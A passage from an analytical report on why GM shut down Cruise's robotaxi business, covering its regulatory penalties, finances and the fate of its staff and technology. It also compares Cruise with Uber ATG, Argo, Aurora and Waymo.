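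Cruise's admission is only partly consistent with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Quinn Emanuel gave most weight to the October 3 briefings, where a bad connection explained some of what officials missed. The criminal charge concerned the written report, which no connection problem could explain. Companies also sometimes admit to charges because a trial would cost more. But Cruise accepted responsibility for an offense that includes intent, so it could no longer rely on the inquiry to claim that it had merely made mistakes.

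| Penalty | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC settlement | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA consent order | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | November 2024 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,112,500** |

The three penalties together came to about 0.06% of Cruise's 2023 costs of $3.58 billion, or a little over five hours of spending. Cruise also paid the injured woman an $8 million settlement, according to SFist. That was nearly four times the total penalties but less than one day's spending.

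The authorities imposed all three penalties for what Cruise had told them or failed to tell them, not for the injury. The penalties were too small to threaten a company of Cruise's size. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise could no longer run the driverless service in San Francisco that was supposed to justify its spending. Cruise's agreement with prosecutors was meant to last until late 2027, but GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the month after Cruise accepted it.

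## GM ends Cruise, November 2023 to early 2025

By November 2023, Cruise had grounded its whole fleet, although California's order applied only in that state. GM's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the nationwide pause as voluntary and says Cruise used it to examine its processes, systems and tools.

At its peak, Cruise ran services in three cities and planned to expand to a dozen more in 2024, according to *Cruise cuts nearly half of staff as GM focuses on consumer AVs* (Wessling, 2025). It had staffed up for that expansion but now had no service.

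### Cuts at Cruise

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. The next month Cruise fired nine top executives and laid off a quarter of its workforce (Transport Topics, *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*). Cruise recorded $529 million in charges for the pause and the restructuring, including $250 million in non-cash charges.

GM also cut Cruise's planned spending for 2024 by about $1 billion. Judging by the accounts, it appears to have met this target. Cruise's adjusted loss, which excludes interest, tax and one-off charges, fell from $2.70 billion in 2023 to $1.70 billion in 2024.

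Although Cruise's reported losses shrank, the cash it used in its operations rose from $1.9 billion to $2.2 billion, so it needed new money at least as urgently as before. Part of the reason for the rise is probably the way Cruise paid its staff. It had given employees shares, which GM offered to buy from them every quarter. After a final offer in April 2024, employees exchanged nearly all their remaining unvested share awards for rights to cash. Severance payments also used cash.

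### The attempted return

Cruise had started 2024 with $1.3 billion, and in June GM lent it another $850 million through a convertible note, a loan that GM could exchange for shares in Cruise. Transport Topics reported that this would last into the first quarter of 2025.

That month GM also appointed Marc Whitten, one of the key engineers behind Microsoft's Xbox, as Cruise's chief executive (Liedtke, 2024, *GM brings in Xbox engineer as CEO to steer beleaguered Cruise robotaxi*). Two presidents, Mo Elshenawy and Craig Glidden, had run Cruise since Vogt left.

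Cruise then gave up its most ambitious vehicle, the Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards are written for cars with these controls, so the Origin would have needed special permission to carry the public in large numbers. GM said using the next version of its Chevrolet Bolt instead would avoid this uncertainty and cost much less per car. Officially, Cruise delayed the Origin indefinitely, and it recorded $631 million in charges, mostly non-cash write-offs.

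By late 2024, Cruise's cars were back on the road with safety drivers in Dallas and Houston, and the company planned to test in California again. In August 2024 it had agreed to put its cars on Uber's network in 2025. Uber had sold ATG expecting that whoever built driverless cars would need its customers, as Cruise now did.

As late as the end of 2024, Cruise was planning to start a paid driverless service in Texas as its next step, in the first quarter of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *GM’s Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters*.

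GM's public statements matched these plans. For more than a year, its executives kept saying that the robotaxis would soon be back and that GM was still committed to Cruise, as Fortune (2024) noted the day after GM announced it was ending the robotaxi program. On GM's third-quarter earnings call, chief executive Mary Barra was still discussing ways to invest in autonomy efficiently, possibly with partners.

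Paul Jacobson, GM's finance chief, told analysts in December that the company had spent the past year assessing its self-driving strategy and talking to potential investors. A company conducting such a review has good reason to sound committed, because doubt would drive away engineers and weaken its bargaining position with investors. GM's assurances were therefore poor evidence of what it was likely to do.

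### The announcement of December 10, 2024

GM (2024) said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work because of "the considerable time and resources that would be needed to scale the business" and an increasingly competitive robotaxi market. It planned to combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving private cars. GM expected to cut its spending by more than $1 billion a year after restructuring Cruise, which it planned to finish in the first half of 2025.

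GM explained its reasoning further on a call with analysts that afternoon. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* quotes the call most fully. Jacobson said that launching and running a robotaxi business would take much more time and capital "beyond the $10 billion we have already invested". He did not think any of the options GM had discussed with investors would serve GM's shareholders. Transport Topics reported that some investors had been interested but that GM's management did not want to spend what the business would still cost. Ford had been in a weaker position with Argo, which had failed to attract any new investors.

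Dave Richardson, who ran software and services engineering, said GM chose driver assistance because it wanted self-driving technology in millions of its own cars. GM planned to get there gradually, by extending Super Cruise to Level 3 and beyond. He thought GM could do this best "without the complexity of building and operating a robotaxi business".

Super Cruise was already on more than 20 models, and customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles in total without a driver. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a human supervises every Super Cruise mile.

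The competition argument is less straightforward. Fortune pointed out that Cruise had only one major competitor, presumably Waymo. But even one competitor can make a market difficult if it is well ahead, and the market had become harder for Cruise partly because it had carried no paying passengers without a driver for more than 13 months.

The October 2023 crash contributed to the closure, although GM mentioned neither the crash nor the permits in its announcement, and no regulator was telling it to close Cruise. Because of the crash and its handling of it, Cruise had lost its service, its founder and a year of planned expansion, while still using about $2 billion of cash a year. The link between crash and closure is more direct than at Uber, where ATG was back on public roads within nine months of its crash and kept going for two more years. Without the crash, GM might still have balked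 at the cost of a much larger fleet, but it would have been judging a growing business that was collecting fares.

Barra ended a robotaxi project she had championed herself, whereas at Ford and Volkswagen new chief executives dropped their predecessors' project.

### What Cruise had cost

GM's annual report gives three years of Cruise's results.

| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
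| Adjusted loss | 1,890 | 2,695 | 1,701 | 6,286 |
| Charges left out of the adjusted loss | 1,057 | 478 | 1,107 | 2,642 |
| **Loss with those charges** | **2,947** | **3,173** | **2,808** | **8,928** |
| Cash used in operations (rounded) | 1,800 | 1,900 | 2,200 | 5,900 |
| Cash GM put into Cruise (rounded) | 2,400 | 500 | 1,300 | 4,200 |

The charges in 2022 came from a change to employees' share awards, and those in 2023 and 2024 came from restructuring. The losses in the table exclude the share borne by Cruise's outside shareholders. Cruise's full operating loss was $3.48 billion in 2023 and $3.04 billion in 2024, according to GM's full-year results (2025).

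Cruise reported revenue of $257 million in 2024, more than double the year before, even though it had no driverless service and no income from riders. GM reclassified most of this revenue as interest and other non-operating income in its group accounts.

By the end of 2024, Cruise had $308 million left. At that year's rate of cash use, its runway was:

$308 million ÷ ($2,233 million ÷ 12) ≈ 1.7 months

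Even that makes Cruise's finances look better than they were, because Cruise had also put off paying $1.3 billion that it owed GM for engineering, equipment and restructuring. By not collecting this money, GM was providing part of its support for Cruise.

The $10 billion Jacobson cited covers GM's spending on Cruise since it bought the company in 2016. Adding it to Cruise's losses would count some money twice, because GM's investment paid for many of those losses. Between 2022 and 2024, GM put $4.2 billion into Cruise and paid SoftBank $2.1 billion for its Cruise shares. If the $10 billion includes both sums, GM spent more than 60% of it in those three years.

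### The choice GM faced

The $10 billion GM had already spent should not have affected the decision, because GM could not recover it by either continuing or stopping. What the money had bought, such as software and experienced engineers, mattered only if it made the remaining work cheaper or more likely to succeed. GM had to compare the further cost of the robotaxi business with the profit it might eventually bring.

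Cruise was spending about $2 billion a year, and GM forecast that it would save more than half of that while keeping the driver assistance work. By that forecast, continuing with robotaxis would have cost roughly $1 billion a year or more.

Suppose GM spends an amount *c* at the end of each year for *n* years. With probability *p*, the business then earns a steady annual profit *P* indefinitely, starting the year after. Otherwise it earns nothing. GM discounts future money at a rate *r*, because it could earn that return elsewhere. It breaks even if:

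*P* = *c* × [(1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1] ÷ *p*

With $1 billion a year for five years, the profit needed is:

| Chance of success | At a 10% return | At a 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $0.6 billion a year | $1.5 billion a year |
| One in two | $1.2 billion a year | $3.0 billion a year |
| One in three | $1.8 billion a year | $4.5 billion a year |

GM's target in its annual report is an average return on invested capital of at least 20%, so the 20% column is relevant. To meet that target with a one-in-three chance of success, Cruise would have had to earn $4.5 billion a year, or about 30% of GM's entire 2024 adjusted profit of $14.9 billion. The gamble looks far more reasonable if the required return is 10%.

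The five years and the odds are invented, since GM published no such forecast. The $1 billion yearly cost is probably too low because it reflects a small test program, and a commercial service in many cities would need far more cars, depots and staff. Doubling the yearly cost would double every figure in the table. If profits grew over time, the required starting profit would be smaller.

The calculation also assumes GM would commit to all five years, which is unfair to Cruise. The best argument for waiting is that GM could have paid for one more year, watched the planned service in Texas and then decided again. But a small service there would have shown whether Cruise's cars could work safely again, while revealing much less about whether thousands of them could make money. GM also had to decide something soon because Cruise was nearly out of cash.

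GM could have afforded to fund Cruise for another year but, like Ford with Argo, preferred to use the money elsewhere. Its automotive business generated $23.9 billion of operating cash in 2024, and GM spent $7.1 billion that year buying back its own shares.

### Investors and critics

Investors had reason to like the lower spending. The day after the announcement, a market commentary titled *General Motors makes a U-turn on Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) emphasized the saving and GM's freedom to concentrate on its main businesses, which were doing well.

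GM's share price shows little sign of a lasting jump after the Cruise decision. GM paid an average of $52.51 for the shares it bought back in December, compared with $55.88 in November. These monthly averages are crude and can hide a one-day rise. GM was also restructuring its business in China at the time, so the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the Cruise decision. GM's shares returned about 50% in 2024, including dividends, but nearly all of the year had passed before GM gave up on robotaxis.

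Vogt wrote on social media that GM were "a bunch of dummies". He had founded Cruise and led it through the crash that grounded it, so he was hardly neutral, but there were other reasons to think GM left too early. Cruise was one of very few companies that had run a paid driverless service, it had Uber as a partner, and it was perhaps a few months from carrying passengers again. If robotaxis became profitable, GM would have given up a position that would take a newcomer years and billions of dollars to build.

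The critics have a good case that GM gave up something valuable, but a weaker one that it should have kept funding Cruise. GM had looked for someone to share the cost and had found no deal it wanted, so continuing would have meant carrying almost all of the risk itself. Whether stopping was a mistake depends mostly on how profitable robotaxis turn out to be and how far Cruise would have remained behind Waymo, and no one could know either in December 2024.

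### The buyout and the layoffs

GM owned about 90% of Cruise when it made the announcement and had agreements that would raise its stake above 97%. It wanted to buy the remaining shares and needed approval from Cruise's board before restructuring Cruise.

GM bought some of the outside shareholders' shares in Cruise in December 2024 and the rest in February 2025, each time for what it described in its accounts as an "insignificant amount". A year earlier, it had carried the outside holdings on its books at $1.8 billion. SoftBank did much better by selling in March 2022 for $2.1 billion. The shareholders who stayed had no protection like that of the investors in Uber's ATG, who got back shares with a stated value equal to their original investment.

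On February 4, 2025, Cruise told staff it was cutting about half of its workforce. It had nearly 2,300 employees at the end of 2024, according to NBC New York's *GM cuts 50% of Cruise staff after ending robotaxi business*, so half would be about 1,150 people. Transport Topics' sources put the number at about 1,000. Laid-off employees received 60 days' notice on full base pay and eight weeks' severance, with two more weeks for each year of service beyond three.

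Whitten and the heads of safety, human resources and government affairs left that week. Glidden told employees that the move away from ride-hailing had "dramatically changed" how many people Cruise needed. About 88% of those who stayed worked in engineering or related jobs.

Cruise recorded a net charge of $522 million for the December decision, much less than Ford's $2.7 billion impairment on Argo. The difference comes from accounting and doesn't show that Cruise cost less overall. Ford's charge mostly reversed an earlier accounting gain, whereas GM had kept Cruise as a subsidiary and counted its costs as losses each year, which left much less to write off at the end.

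The shutdown was inexpensive by Cruise's standards. GM's *Form 10-K* (2026) shows that GM paid $347 million in cash for Cruise's restructuring in 2025, about four months of the expected annual saving. That brought total cash payments for the restructuring since the 2023 pause to $633 million, and GM had finished it by the end of 2025.

Cruise's reported loss fell to $273 million in 2025, $1.43 billion less than in 2024. Part of the drop came from GM moving the continuing engineering work, and its costs, into its North American car business. GM had forecast a benefit of only $0.5 billion from lower spending at Cruise that year.

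## Where the staff, technology and money went, 2021 to 2026

The three ventures together employed about 5,500 people shortly before their owners gave them up. A little over half moved in a group to a team that kept working on automated driving.

| Venture | Staff near the end | Largest group that moved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATG | About 1,200 | About 1,200, to Aurora | Nearly all |
| Argo | More than 2,000 | About 550, to Ford's Latitude AI | About a quarter |
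| Cruise | Nearly 2,300 | About 1,150, kept by GM | About half |

All three counts are rough. Smart Cities Dive (2020), citing Wired, reported that Aurora would take on ATG's whole staff and triple its own workforce, but no public count shows how many people accepted or how long they stayed. Google lists about 2,000 employees at Aurora now, but not where they came from. Ford's figure includes some people who never worked at Argo. The Cruise figure covers those who kept their jobs after the February 2025 cuts, about 1,000 of them in engineering or related roles. There is no reliable count of those who left later or whom GM rehired.

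Several of the founders and senior engineers are easier to follow, and most of them stayed in the field.

| Person | Earlier | Then | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew Bagnell | Uber ATG | Aurora | |
| Chris Urmson | Google | Aurora | |
| Sterling Anderson | Tesla | Aurora | GM |
| Peter Rander | Uber ATG | Argo | Stack AV |
| Bryan Salesky | Google | Argo | Stack AV |
| Kyle Vogt | Cruise | The Bot Company (household robots) | |

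Anderson co-founded the company that bought ATG and now, as GM's chief product officer, oversees what GM kept of Cruise.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

ATG had worked mainly on passenger cars, but Aurora put trucks first. FreightWaves' *Uber hands over autonomous driving unit to Aurora* described the sale as part of a wider move from robotaxis to trucking and food delivery. A freight truck spends most of its trip on highways, where it meets few pedestrians or cyclists, and it can repeat the same route for months. Aurora kept working on cars at first. In early 2021 it agreed with Toyota and Denso, two of ATG's former investors, to develop self-driving minivans for ride-hailing networks, including Uber's, but it has not launched such a service.

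Aurora began paid driverless freight runs in Texas at the end of April 2025, more than four years after it took over ATG. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the company's trucks drove more than 20,000 driverless miles in the first two months, in daylight and clear weather, and started running at night in July. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports a total of 440,000 miles by June 2026. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's trucks drove about as far in those 14 months as four drivers would have.

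For most of that time, the trucks had someone in the cab. A couple of weeks after the launch, Paccar, the maker of Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The observers did not drive, but Aurora had to pay them, which removed much of the saving that driverless freight is meant to bring. Aurora depended on Paccar for trucks, so Paccar had a say in how Aurora ran them, though no regulator had ordered the change. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company still did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks.

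Aurora got around the problem by buying truck tractors from another manufacturer, International Motors, and hiring an engineering firm, Roush Industries, to fit them with Aurora's second-generation hardware. Aurora said in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that the new fleet would run "without a partner-requested observer". The trucks went into service in July, when Aurora's network had 10 driverless routes across the southern United States (Aurora, 2026).

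Urmson told analysts on July 29 that Aurora was operating 25 trucks, only a handful of them the new type. The company expected to have 20 to 25 of the new trucks by the end of September and "a couple of hundred" trucks in all by the end of December. To reach that total, it would have to add nearly two trucks a day from October through December, far faster than it had ever grown.

Customers seem to want trucks with Aurora's system. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a large freight carrier, has agreed to buy 500, and Paxton expects Roush's production to reach 1,000 trucks in 2027. After that, Aurora plans a cheaper third generation of hardware, which the parts maker Aumovio is due to start manufacturing in the second half of 2027. Aurora wants Paccar and Volvo to install its system on their own assembly lines. Volvo's self-driving unit plans to start driverless operations early in 2027.

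In the second quarter of 2026, Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million, TTNews reported. It lost $492 million in the first half of the year, a faster rate than the $696 million ATG lost in all of 2020. Aurora expected quarterly revenue of $8 million by the end of 2026, and FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that the company expected 2027 revenue to be 150% above its late-2026 level. Even revenue several times larger would cover only a small part of Aurora's current losses.

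Self-driving research continued after Uber sold ATG to Aurora, but other shareholders took on the cost, and they have been willing to pay it so far. Aurora was worth about $12.3 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to Google's market data, more than the $10 billion Urmson claimed for the combined company in 2020.

By the four senses of "stopped", ATG closed as a venture and its robotaxi fleet left the road for good, but much of its staff went on building automated driving systems. What happened to its software is less clear. Aurora acquired all of it, along with the patents and test data, but already had a system of its own. The values in Aurora's accounts suggest it mainly wanted ATG's engineers.

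### What Uber got for its Aurora shares

After the sale, Uber held about 137 million Aurora shares. When Aurora went public in November 2021, it exchanged each old share for about 2.17 new ones, so Uber then held roughly 297 million. The deal price of $19.66 per old share was equivalent to about $9.06 per new share.

Uber first used its Aurora stake to borrow. In May 2025 it sold $1.15 billion of exchangeable notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for Aurora shares or their value (Uber, 2025). The notes pay no interest and fall due in 2028. They are backed by about 157 million Aurora shares, around half of Uber's holding, according to a copy of the same filing. Uber got cash immediately and kept the shares for the time being. But if Aurora's share price is low in 2028, the lenders will prefer their money back, and Uber will have to repay the $1.15 billion.

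In August 2026, Uber reportedly sold 72 million shares at $6.62 each, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *优步据称以每股6.62美元的价格出售7200万股Aurora股票* (2026). That comes to:

72 million × $6.62 ≈ $477 million

The sale price was about 27% below the 2020 deal price, but well above the value recorded for Uber's ordinary shares in Aurora's accounts. This sale alone raised more than the $400 million in cash that Uber paid Aurora at closing.

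By September 19, 2026, Uber owned less than 10% of Aurora, down from about 26% at the start, according to a headline on Stock World's *Aurora Innovation Aktie*. The stake fell partly because Aurora had issued new shares to other investors. In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora still made up 37% of Uber's reported holdings, according to 13foresight, which tracks the share portfolios that companies report to regulators.

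Uber has done reasonably well out of its Aurora shares, but the deal did not bring driverless cars to its network, as Uber had said it wanted. Its freight brokerage, Uber Freight, was one of the first customers for Aurora's driverless trucks, but Uber had to go to other companies for driverless passenger cars.

### Uber's robotaxis from other companies

Uber now has so many robotaxi partners that no single developer could replace them all. Morningstar's *Uber Robotaxi Leader to Depart Next Month* (2026) lists the British start-up Wayve, the Chinese developer WeRide, Amazon's Zoox and Hyundai's Motional among them. Some ATG employees had argued for a deal with Motional in 2020, before Uber sold ATG.

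陆 (2026), in *业绩增长却裁员10%，Uber加速收购与自动驾驶布局*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes three larger commitments from 2026:

- In March, Uber and the electric carmaker Rivian announced that Uber or its fleet partners expected to buy 10,000 self-driving R2 cars, with an option on up to 40,000 more in 2030.
- On August 14, Uber and Pony.ai agreed to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities.
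- On August 20, Uber opened its Dubai service to driverless cars from Apollo Go, which belongs to the Chinese internet company Baidu.

The first order alone is for about 40 times as many cars as ATG had built by the spring of 2019. The order is still a plan, and Uber can share the purchases with partners, so the comparison is a better measure of Uber's ambitions than of its current service.

Uber is also spending far more on robotaxis than it did on ATG. Ehsan (2026), in *Uber Is Cutting 10% of Its Workforce*, puts the investment at $10 billion, four times the roughly $2.5 billion that ATG reportedly cost in its first five years. The $10 billion is a headline figure from an investment site, so it is only a rough guide. The spending also differs in kind, because ATG's money went mostly on research that might have produced nothing, whereas a working car can carry passengers or be resold.

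In September 2026, Uber announced about 3,300 job cuts while continuing these investments (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth*). Khosrowshahi told staff that the company had too many layers and wanted to put its resources into a few large opportunities, including self-driving cars. Uber had been unprofitable in 2020, but it earned $2.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, although $1.6 billion of that came from changes in the value of its shareholdings. In October, Sarfraz Maredia, who ran the robotaxi partnerships, announced that he would leave in November for a job outside the field.

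The number of developers that have signed up with Uber supports Khosrowshahi's bet that they would need its customers, though those customers seem to be worth most to developers that have few of their own. Waymo, by contrast, has its own app and keeps launching it in new cities. In July 2026, reports said that Uber and Waymo would end their exclusive arrangements in Austin and Atlanta.

### Argo's engineers at Ford and Stack AV

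Argo's staff and technology are more scattered than ATG's because no single company took them over. Ford set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, in March 2023 with about 550 employees, most of them from Argo. Latitude kept a base in Pittsburgh and took on the job of developing BlueCruise until drivers could take their eyes off the road, a goal Farley had described when he closed Argo.

In January 2026, Ford said it would offer eyes-off driving in 2028, more than five years after Argo closed, starting with a new family of cheaper electric vehicles. Ford had shut Argo partly because it expected no profitable Level 4 business before late 2027, yet the simpler system it chose instead is due no earlier than that. However, Ford can sell BlueCruise in the meantime, whereas Argo had almost nothing to sell.

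Argo's technology came closer to being abandoned than that of Uber ATG or Cruise. Nobody continued its driving system as a whole, although many of the people who wrote it stayed in the field. Ford had concluded that building parts of the system into its own cars would be too expensive, so it set up Latitude mainly to keep the engineers. There they had to apply what they had learned about maps, sensors and testing to cars with cheaper equipment and a person in the driver's seat.

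In September 2023, less than a year after Argo closed, two of its founders, Salesky and Rander, launched Stack AV, a Pittsburgh developer of self-driving trucks, with Brett Browning, another former Argo executive. SoftBank, which had also invested in ATG and Cruise, backed the company with a reported $1 billion or more. Stack started with about 150 people, but the number who came from Argo is not public. As a private company, it publishes much less than Aurora about its miles, customers and costs, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to a driverless service.

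SoftBank's investment was surprisingly large, given that Ford had failed to find a buyer for Argo only months earlier. At Stack, the founders had no city robotaxi fleet to maintain and no carmaker with a competing plan. A smaller company with a narrower goal was much easier to fund, even with the same people in charge. But self-driving trucking is also risky, and Paxton describes the field in the early 2020s as "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects".

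### Volkswagen's driverless van without Argo

Volkswagen replaced Argo with Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology company. In July 2023 Volkswagen began testing ID. Buzz vans with Mobileye's system in Austin, where Argo had run cars without drivers the year before. In June 2025 Volkswagen presented a production version for robotaxi fleets, the ID. Buzz AD, which it sells with booking and fleet software from its subsidiary MOIA.

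Uber is one of the intended customers. In April 2025, it and Volkswagen announced that they would put thousands of the vans on Uber's network over the following decade, starting in Los Angeles in 2026 with human operators on board at first. When Volkswagen was working with Argo, it did not expect a robotaxi service in Germany before 2025. If the newer plans hold, closing Argo will have delayed Volkswagen by perhaps a year or two.

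Argo's closure set Volkswagen back more in money and staff than in time. Volkswagen had merged its Munich subsidiary AID into Argo, so it had no AID to take back when Argo closed. It has not said how many Argo engineers it hired. It now depends on a supplier for the driving system, which is cheaper than owning half of Argo but gives it less control over when the system improves.

### Cruise's software in GM's private cars

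GM owned Cruise outright by February 2025, so it kept the software, the patents and the records of about 5 million driverless miles. It also kept about half of the staff. In October 2025, GM said it would use AI models trained on those miles, along with Cruise's simulation tools, to develop a system that lets drivers look away from the road on highways. The system would first appear in the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028.

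A year later, on October 25, Compton (2026) reported in *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs* that GM would offer the system on more of its vehicles and hoped software and connected services would bring in growing revenue. GM makes much of its money on pickups and large SUVs, so the extension matters more than the first Cadillac. It gives the former Cruise engineers a far larger possible market than a robotaxi fleet had. But GM has yet to show how many buyers will pay for the system.

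Anderson went further in June 2026, telling Business Insider of GM's work on private cars and the robotaxi business, "Ultimately, the two converge." Popa (2026), in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*, explains that GM plans to start on highways and widen the area where its cars can drive themselves until it matches that of a robotaxi fleet. Popa sees this as a way for GM to keep a ride-hailing business possible, eighteen months after it stopped funding one.

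A robotaxi is a large step beyond GM's eyes-off system, however. The eyes-off system can hand control back to the person in the driver's seat, but a robotaxi must stop safely on its own, detect whether it has hit someone, and connect to remote staff who can help. Cruise's car failed at this in October 2023. Highway driving with an owner behind the wheel gives GM little practice in these situations, and its cars would have to handle them before they could pick up passengers without a driver.

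Anderson's statement is also about the distant future, and he made it while promoting a product GM wants to sell. Like GM's assurances about Cruise in 2024, it is weak evidence of what GM will do, though it is better evidence of how GM regards the technology. GM closed its robotaxi business without ruling out self-driving cars, and Richardson had already said in December 2024 that GM would go beyond Level 3 step by step.

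Cruise's technical work has continued at a slower pace, for privately owned cars instead of robotaxis. The parts that only a robotaxi needs have fared worst, because private owners do not need a shuttle without a steering wheel or software that sends hundreds of empty cars around a city.

### What the successors could not take over

The companies that took over the staff and software mostly had no use for the fleets. Aurora wanted to work on trucks, and Ford and GM wanted systems for cars they would sell to customers. ATG and Cruise each had hundreds of cars, but a test car is valuable mainly to the team whose sensors and software it carries. The Origin was a total loss as a product because GM had designed it to run without a driver and nobody could turn it into an ordinary car.

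Permits were even harder to transfer. California approves a particular company's operations, so a new operator has to apply to the DMV and the CPUC itself. Cruise waited about eight months for permission to charge for rides all day throughout San Francisco, and had it for only 75 days before the DMV suspended its permits. GM would have to go through both agencies again to run its private cars as robotaxis in California, and they would have Cruise's record on file.

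Local knowledge is also hard to preserve. ATG, Argo and Cruise had mapped their cities in detail, but those maps go out of date as streets change. They had also trained remote staff, set up depots and worked out procedures with fire departments and police. A company that later starts a service in one of those cities can hire people who did this work, but must redo most of it.

The largest loss is probably time, as the successors' dates show.

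| Venture | Furthest it got without a safety driver | Successor's product |
|---|---|---|
| ATG | Never drove without one | Aurora: driverless trucks, from April 2025 |
| Argo | Carried employees in two cities, May 2022 | Ford: eyes-off driving, planned for 2028 |
| Cruise | Carried paying passengers from June 2022 | GM: eyes-off highway driving, planned for 2028 |

Aurora has gone further than ATG ever did, although on easier roads. The cars Ford and GM plan for 2028 will still need a licensed driver in the seat, so they are aiming for less than Argo and Cruise had done in 2022. The years between have not been entirely wasted, because the new systems have to be cheap enough to sell and reliable across a whole highway network. But neither carmaker has given a date for a car that can drive through a city with nobody at the wheel, as Cruise's cars did every night.

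## Why these three closed while Waymo went on

In August 2023, Cruise and Waymo both had the CPUC's permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Sixteen months later GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis, while Waymo kept growing. Waymo has also lost money heavily and had trouble with regulators, so those problems alone don't explain why the other three closed.

### The causes side by side

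| | ATG | Argo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | Killed a pedestrian, March 2018 | None that its owners cited | Dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 |
| Regulator's order | Arizona suspension, 2018 | None known | California suspension, 2023 |
| Technical progress at the end | Safety drivers in every car | Driverless cars carrying employees | Safety drivers again, after 16 months of paid driverless rides |
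| Annual loss | $696 million (2020) | Not published | $3.04 billion (2024) |
| Owners | Uber, with minority investors | Ford and Volkswagen, equally | GM, with minority investors |
| Parent's other use for the money | Rides and food delivery | Driver assistance (Ford), other suppliers (Volkswagen) | Driver assistance |
| Time from crash to exit | About 33 months | Not applicable | About 14 months |

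The losses are only roughly comparable, because ATG's is a net loss and Cruise's an operating loss.

In all three cases, the parent had another use for the money that promised a quicker return, and the venture was not carrying paying passengers without a safety driver when its owner gave it up. ATG and Argo had never reached that stage, and Cruise had lost its service more than 13 months earlier. The three cases don't share a crash or a government order, since Argo had neither. Technical progress doesn't explain the closures well either, since Argo's cars could drive with nobody at the wheel when Ford and Volkswagen closed it, while ATG's had never done so when Uber sold it.

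GM exited sooner after Cruise's crash than Uber did after ATG's, probably in part because Cruise's crash did more damage. But Cruise was also using cash about four times as fast, so GM would have had to decide on new funding sooner than Uber did even if the two crashes had been equally harmful.

### Waymo's service and its funding

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, four years before Cruise began and six before Uber set up ATG. Waymo's ride service stayed small for a long time. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week, and by November more than 500,000.

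Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities at the end of October. In February it served six metropolitan areas and planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo, so by October it was well behind schedule.

Waymo raised $16 billion that February at a valuation of $126 billion, including the new money. That was about 17 times what Ford's finance chief thought Argo was worth in 2020. Outside firms such as Sequoia Capital and DST Global led the round, but Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) says Alphabet was expected to contribute $13 billion of it. Waymo did not disclose the exact split. In October it borrowed $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone, its first debt financing.

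If the Bloomberg figure is right, Alphabet supplied about 62% of the year's $21 billion, so Waymo still depends mainly on its parent, as the other ventures did. But its outside backers are an important difference. GM looked for partners for Cruise and found no deal it wanted, and Argo attracted no new investors.

Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's loss. It reports Waymo together with several smaller businesses as "Other Bets", which lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. If Waymo accounted for only half of that loss, it would be losing money faster than Cruise did in its worst year. If it accounted for all of it, the money raised in 2026 would last:

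$21 billion ÷ ($2.05 billion × 4) ≈ 2.6 years

The estimate is crude because it includes other businesses' losses and leaves out the cost of buying cars and any cash Waymo already had. Even so, Waymo is in a far better position than Cruise, which had less than two months' cash left at the end of 2024.

Alphabet can also bear the loss more easily. The Other Bets loss equaled about 5% of Alphabet's operating income for the quarter, while Cruise's adjusted loss in 2024 equaled about 11% of GM's adjusted profit.

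Alphabet has other things to spend money on, however. It put $51.4 billion into capital projects in the same quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, mostly on AI computing infrastructure. Its shares lost $482 billion in value the day after it published the results. Analysts blamed the search business, but Hong points out that Waymo has to expand inside a company whose shareholders are worried about spending. Alphabet has a better use for its money than Waymo but has been able to pay for both, so having a better use is not enough to make a parent close a venture.

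### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, more than 50 times Cruise's total. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the parts of town where its cars drive most. By that comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone and 82% fewer that caused any injury, regardless of fault.

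Waymo had about 3 crashes of the first kind, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Three is a small number, but even with twice as many crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 90% lower than the human rate.

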